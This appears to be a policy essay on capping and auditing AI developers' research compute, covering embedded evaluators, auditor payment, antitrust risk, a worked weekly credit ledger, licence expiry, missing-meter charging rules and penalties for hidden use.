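Industry resistance has also weakened. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later decision to require tracking software at many foreign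 cloud companies makes Foster's account more believable. But locating a chip is much easier than metering it, so an industry claim that meters are infeasible could be right.

### Auditors inside the companies

AI developers began admitting outside evaluators in late 2026, and a compute auditor would need similar access. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have equipment, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

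Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level. A compute auditor would need more than the lowest level, because there the developer could suppress a report that it had exceeded its allocation.

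METR's current access might be enough to compare total chip-hours with a ledger, but probably not to check what the hours were for. METR still can't see customer data or model architecture, and research code often reveals the architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about compute among the commercially sensitive facts that Anthropic won't publish. This is reasonable because a competitor could use a detailed ledger to infer when the next model was coming. The auditor could see the full ledger and publish only whether the developer stayed within its allocation and the size of any discrepancy.

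OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz approves of the choices but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research, one of the four, had argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), because some dangerous behaviour appears long before a model is finished. Apollo would benefit from more of this work, but the same reasoning applies to compute, since an auditor who arrives after a training run can only document an overrun.

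Both companies admit evaluators voluntarily and choose them. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would review models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that audits may lack enforcement power and wants Anthropic to explain how to give them enough. The issuer of a pre-paid allocation could penalise a failed audit simply by withholding the next instalment until the auditor has approved the last.

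A state would also have to decide who may call themselves an auditor. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but enrolment alone doesn't prove that an auditor can read a scheduler's logs or test a chip's meter.

### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, but has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits that fund their own work avoid this conflict, but they depend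 on donors and may not be able to afford permanent teams at several developers.

How auditors are chosen and paid can greatly affect what they report. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some pollution auditors to factories at random, had them paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

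An issuer of compute could copy this. A fee of one cent per GPU-hour would raise $216,000 from the example allocation, or 0.5% of the value of the chip time at $2 per hour. That would pay for about four auditors for 90 days at $200,000 a year each. The regulator would choose the auditors and rotate them between developers, although rotation would expose the secrets of several competitors to each auditor. Strict rules on auditors' later employment would be important, because a developer could otherwise reward a lenient auditor with a job.

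### Why competitors can't safely set their own quotas

Developers could agree on allocations among themselves and hire a common auditor without waiting for a regulator, but in the United States this could be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit each company's research compute looks a lot like a cartel's production quotas. The meter and auditor would add to the legal risk, because they would help the companies catch anyone who broke the agreement.

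Holland & Knight explains that the outcome would depend heavily on which of two tests a court applied. Under the "rule of reason", a judge weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But some agreements, such as price fixing and plain restrictions on output, are illegal "per se", so the court doesn't examine their effects. If a judge put a compute quota in this category, the developers would be unlikely to succeed in defending it on safety grounds.

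The law firm expects courts to view companies that jointly fund safety research while deciding their own timelines much more favorably than companies that agree to slow down together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but only partly covers agreements on pace. A company can limit its own compute without any agreement, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run, and embedded evaluators don't require competitors to coordinate either.

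Joint signing would raise the same problem if developers held the keys. Under a two-of-three rule, two companies could put a third out of business by refusing to renew its credit. Independent authorities should therefore hold the keys. Even if a government set the quotas, developers could lobby for ones that suited them. Allocations based on past use, for example, would preserve the largest companies' lead and give a new competitor almost nothing to start with.

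## A worked allocation for one developer

Suppose a developer has AI chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s, ten times the earlier example cluster. Over a 90-day quarter, the chips provide 216 million H100-equivalent GPU-hours. Under the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen propose, the developer may use 32.4 million of them for capabilities research. The example is invented, and no issuer has granted such an allocation.

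That is a small research budget by current standards. At 40% utilisation it comes to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than 5% of what a frontier model reportedly takes to train. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use up more than five years of the research allowance.

The issuer has two controls. Each chip needs a licence that covers a week of any kind of work. The scheduler, run by an independent operator, keeps a separate balance for research. Every Monday the issuer adds 2.52 million GPU-hours to this balance, enough to keep 15,000 chips busy all week. Unused hours stay in the balance until the end of the quarter.

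### Five weeks in the ledger

The developer starts a training run on 12,000 chips, which consumes about 2 million GPU-hours a week, and uses another 400,000 for smaller experiments. The table shows the research balance in thousands of GPU-hours.

| Week | Opening balance | Issued | Spent | Adjustment | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: normal | 0 | 2,520 | 2,420 | 0 | 100 |
| 2: chips fail | 100 | 2,520 | 2,420 | −48 | 152 |
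| 3: auditor disputes a project | 152 | 2,520 | 2,420 | +48 | 300 |
| 4: balance runs out | 300 | 2,520 | 1,920 | −900 | 0 |
| 5: panel settles the dispute | 0 | 2,520 | 2,420 | +600 | 700 |

In week 1, the chip meters record 16.8 million GPU-hours. The ledger lists 2.42 million for research, 13.2 million for customers and other permitted work, and 1.18 million idle, which add up to the same total. A single job can use a noticeable part of the research balance. The sample log published by Dean and Larsen includes a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, that job would count as about 221,000 H100-equivalent GPU-hours, nearly 9% of a week's credit.

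At the end of Wednesday in week 2, a power fault destroys 500 of the chips in the training run. All 12,000 chips stop, and the developer loses the hour of work since the last save. It gets no refund for those 12,000 GPU-hours, because the chips did the work and the issuer can't be sure the results are gone. The run then resumes with spare chips.

From outside, a dead chip looks the same as a working chip with a disabled meter, so the ledger keeps charging the research balance for the 500 chips that have stopped reporting. This comes to 48,000 GPU-hours over the remaining four days. The following week, an inspector confirms that the chips are broken, and the issuer returns the credit.

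In week 3, the auditor questions a project that used 900,000 GPU-hours to build a tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning. The developer recorded it as safety research, but Dean and Larsen would count a project that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. The developer disagrees, and a review panel takes the case. Until the panel decides, the issuer deducts the full amount from the next instalment, because it can return credit later but can't take back what the developer has learned. Dean and Larsen would also have companies state in their disclosures that they aren't misclassifying research, which would make a wrong label harder to excuse.

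The deduction leaves 1.92 million GPU-hours for week 4, but the developer needs 2.42 million. Credit runs out early on Saturday afternoon. The scheduler has warned the developer, so the run saves its parameters and stops. The chatbot stays online, and the developer can use the 12,000 idle chips to serve customers until Monday. If the developer had cancelled its smaller experiments at the start of the week, the run could have continued until Sunday afternoon.

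The panel then decides that two-thirds of the disputed project had no significant effect on capabilities. The issuer returns 600,000 GPU-hours, but the training run has lost about a day and a half. A three-month review would do far more damage, so the panel needs a short deadline.

### Licence length and the delay before a halt

If the issuer wants to halt all research, the scheduler's operator can refuse new research jobs immediately. But if the developer bypasses the scheduler, the chips keep running until their licences run out. A licence covers any work, so the developer could switch the whole cluster to research in the meantime.

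The table assumes that licences expire on a fixed date, so that a developer can't stockpile them, and that the issuer tops up each chip when half its credit is left.

| Most credit a chip can hold | Longest delay before a halt | GPU-hours the whole cluster could still use | Signing failure that never stops the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 1.2 million | Up to 6 hours |
| 1 day | 1 day | 2.4 million | Up to 12 hours |
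| 1 week | 1 week | 16.8 million | Up to 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 72 million | Up to 15 days |

A week's credit therefore lets a defiant developer work for up to another week, which amounts to half the quarter's research allowance. With 12 hours of credit, it would be less than 4%.

Short licences make accidents more expensive. Suppose the signing service fails for a day. Chips with a week's credit keep working, but chips that hold at most 12 hours' credit stop for 12 to 18 hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 per chip-hour, based on an index of completed rentals. At that price, the idle cluster would waste $3.3–4.9 million of chip time, and the developer might also lose customers.

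The rental market may soon give a better idea of what interruptions cost. S&P Global Energy has introduced separate daily prices for on-demand and interruptible chips, and the difference would show how much extra renters pay for reliability. That difference would probably understate the harm to the example developer, though, because someone who loses one rented server can move to another, while a licence failure could stop all 100,000 chips at once.

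Petrie leaves the number of licences per chip open, so that regulators can balance the burden on owners against the ability to stop chips in an emergency. A week seems reasonable for slowing research over months or years. If a model were attacking other computers, a week would be much too long, and the authorities would need a faster method, such as cutting the data centre's power.

### A 6% error against a 15% cap

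Dean and Larsen's estimated audit error of about 6% would amount to 13 million GPU-hours if it applied to all compute. That is 40% of the research allowance. In general,

excess research = e / c

where e is the share of all compute that the developer can mislabel without being caught, c is the cap, and the result is a fraction of the allowance. If the issuer lowered the cap to 5%, the same 6% error would let the developer more than double its research. To keep the excess below a tenth of a 15% allowance, the auditor would have to reduce e to 1.5%.

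Small faults in individual meters matter much less than mislabelling, which lets the developer draw on the much larger pool of compute outside the cap. If each of the 100,000 meters were wrong by about 1%, independently and in either direction, the total would typically be wrong by only 0.003%. A 1% undercount shared by every meter wouldn't cancel out, but it would still give the developer only 1% more research.

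The issuer could hold back credit to allow for the error. If it issued only 19.4 million GPU-hours and the developer hid another 13 million, the true total would still be 32.4 million. But an honest developer would lose 40% of its allowance. It would be fairer to withhold a smaller amount and release it as the auditor finishes checking each period.

### Charging for a silent meter

An issuer of compute could adapt the US emissions trading rule for missing readings. Power plants must hold allowances for the sulphur dioxide they emit, and monitors record how much is in their exhaust gas. If a plant burns fuel without a valid reading, the federal regulation *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* (eCFR) requires it to supply a substitute value, using readings from a certified backup monitor first.

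If there is no backup, the value depends on how reliable the monitor has been and how long the gap lasts. The first three columns follow eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The last column applies the rule to a hypothetical group of 1,000 chips, of which 200 usually do research. Over the past 720 hours, the 90th percentile was 400 chips, the 95th was 500, and the maximum was 700.

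| Monitor's availability | Length of gap | Substitute for each missing hour | Research GPU-hours charged per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after the gap | 200 |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 400 |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after the gap | 200 |
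| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 500 |
| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest value in the past 720 valid hours | 700 |
| Under 80% | Any | Highest value the plant could produce | 1,000 |

If the group's meters stopped reporting for 48 hours, its usual research would have used 9,600 GPU-hours in that time. The deduction from the developer's allocation would be 19,200 GPU-hours if the meters had been reliable and 48,000 if they had worked less than 80% of the time, which would give the developer a good reason to repair them quickly. Power plants can use lower values if they prove that their pollution controls worked throughout the gap. A developer could similarly use independent power readings to show that its chips were off.

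The rule would leave a loophole if it were copied exactly. A developer could use a group of chips to serve customers until their meters stopped reporting, run research on them for 24 hours, and return them to serving customers before the meters resumed. The hours before and after the gap would show no research, so none of the gap would count against the developer's research allowance. If the developer did this on the whole cluster for 5% of the quarter, it would gain 10.8 million GPU-hours, equal to a third of that allowance.

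The rule for nitrogen oxides is harder to exploit. When a reliable monitor has a short gap, the plant fills it with the average reading from the past 2,160 valid hours at similar output, instead of the hours just before and after. An issuer could compare power draw in the same way, but this wouldn't help with chips that had never done any recorded research.

It would be safer to count all hours without meter readings as research until the developer provides other evidence, as in week 2 of the ledger. This need not penalize a developer for a lost connection, because a chip can store its signed readings while offline and send them later. But if every meter stopped reporting for a day, the provisional charge would be 2.4 million GPU-hours, almost a full week's credit, so the issuer would have to correct mistakes quickly.

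### Rules for the balance

The issuer also has to decide how developers obtain credit and what they can do with it. These choices affect who does research and when more than they affect the total amount of research.

| Rule | Effect in the example | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Free grant | The developer pays nothing for 32.4 million GPU-hours | Developers that receive large grants |
| Auction | Developers bid against each other | The government, and developers with the most money |
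| Weekly expiry | The 100,000 GPU-hours left after week 1 disappear | An issuer that wants to halt research quickly |
| Carry-over | The developer can save credit for a larger experiment | Developers with irregular workloads |
| Transfer | Another developer can buy the 700,000 GPU-hours left after week 5 | The seller, and a buyer that is short of credit |
| Overdraft | The training run doesn't stop in week 4 | Developers in the middle of a run |
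| Customer services continue at zero | The chatbot stays online | Customers, and developers that disguise research as service |

**Grants and auctions.** Research credit is worth the difference between a chip's value in research and what customers would pay to use it. If an hour of research is worth $10 to the developer and customers would pay $2.74, the credit is worth $7.26 an hour, or $235 million for the quarter. The developer keeps this value if the credit is granted for free, while an auction gives some of it to the government but lets the richest company outbid the others.

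If the issuer grants allocations for free, it also needs a formula for dividing them. Suppose three developers have 100,000, 50,000 and 10,000 chips. A 15% cap gives them 32.4, 16.2 and 3.2 million GPU-hours. If the issuer divided the same total equally, each would get 17.3 million. The largest could then use only 8% of its compute for research, while the smallest could use 80%. Equal grants would help new competitors, but they would also encourage companies to split up to claim extra grants.

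A tax is another way to charge for credit. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof recommends a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax below it, and a separate cap on individual training runs to guard against evasion. The caps are for dangers that could arise suddenly, and the tax is for those that grow more smoothly with capabilities. In the example, the first 10.8 million GPU-hours could be free, the next 10.8 million could cost $1 per GPU-hour, and the last 10.8 million could cost $3 per GPU-hour. Using the full allowance would cost $43.2 million, which would give the developer a reason to use less.

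**Expiry and carry-over.** If credit never expired within the quarter, the developer could save all of it and run the whole cluster on research for the last 13.5 days. This wouldn't exceed the allowance, but it would permit a much larger experiment than 15,000 chips could complete in the same time. Weekly expiry would prevent this, though the developer might run pointless jobs at the end of each week rather than lose credit. Letting it carry over up to two weeks' worth would be a sensible compromise, since the whole cluster would use that up in about two days.

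Unspent credit should probably lapse at the end of the quarter, because it becomes more valuable as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a GPU-hour saved for three months does about 32% more useful work.

**Transfers.** Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that several startups and exchanges want to offer GPU-hour futures, which are contracts to buy or sell GPU-hours at a later date for an agreed price. None has regulatory approval yet, and it is unclear whether GPU-hours are interchangeable enough to support a futures market. Research credit would have the same problem because its value depends on the chip and the conversion ratio.

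The bigger problem with letting developers trade credit is that the most advanced developer, which the issuer may want to slow, may well offer the highest price. Trading suits emissions because regulators care mainly about the total, but an issuer with that aim also cares who uses the compute. The simplest rule would be to ban transfers between developers but let each company move credit among its own projects.

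A small overdraft would work like the emergency credit on household meters. In the example, a limit of two days' research credit, or 720,000 GPU-hours, would cover the shortfall of 500,000 in week 4, and the issuer would deduct the overdrawn hours from the next instalment. The issuer shouldn't allow overdrafts in the last week of the quarter unless it can recover the credit in the next quarter.

Keeping customer services online makes an empty research balance much less disruptive, but it also leaves the developer with all of its chips. The AI Futures Project warns that progress could become very fast if an international agreement collapses after compute has been kept out of capabilities work. The example developer could likewise switch 85,000 chips to research on the day its allocation ended.

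### Penalties and the value of extra compute

Rental prices give a lower bound for what a developer could gain by cheating. The 13 million GPU-hours that an audit might miss would cost $35.5 million at the transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. At $3.53, the preliminary median in a series of 36 advertised prices that EconoTimes cites, they would cost $45.7 million. The two prices come from different samples, so the gap between them isn't a discount a large customer could expect.

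A penalty tied to rental prices could also stop matching what compute is worth to developers. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rental prices and AI token prices moved in opposite directions in 2026. An extra hour may be worth far more than the market rate to a developer that has used up its research credit. If the hidden hours secured the $1 billion lead from the earlier example, each would be worth about $77, or 28 times the transaction price.

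The table shows the smallest penalty that would make cheating unprofitable on average.

| Value of a hidden GPU-hour | 95% chance of discovery | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | $37 million | $71 million | $355 million |
| $3.53 | $48 million | $91 million | $457 million |
| $77 | $1.05 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |

For comparison, the EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. This is well above the rental value, but if the developer valued its lead at $1 billion, the fine would deter it only if the chance of discovery were above about two-thirds.

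If the issuer penalizes hidden use by deducting future credit, it doesn't have to guess what an hour is worth, because a developer that values research time highly also loses more when that time is withheld. At a 50% chance of discovery, the issuer would have to deduct at least two hours for every hidden hour. At 10%, it would have to deduct ten, or 130 million GPU-hours, the developer's research allowance for a full year. This works less well if the developer thinks the next few months will decide the race, because it may then care little about next year's credit.

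Better detection allows smaller penalties. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them by law might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute if the government is willing to punish violations harshly, though it would still prefer auditors inside the companies.
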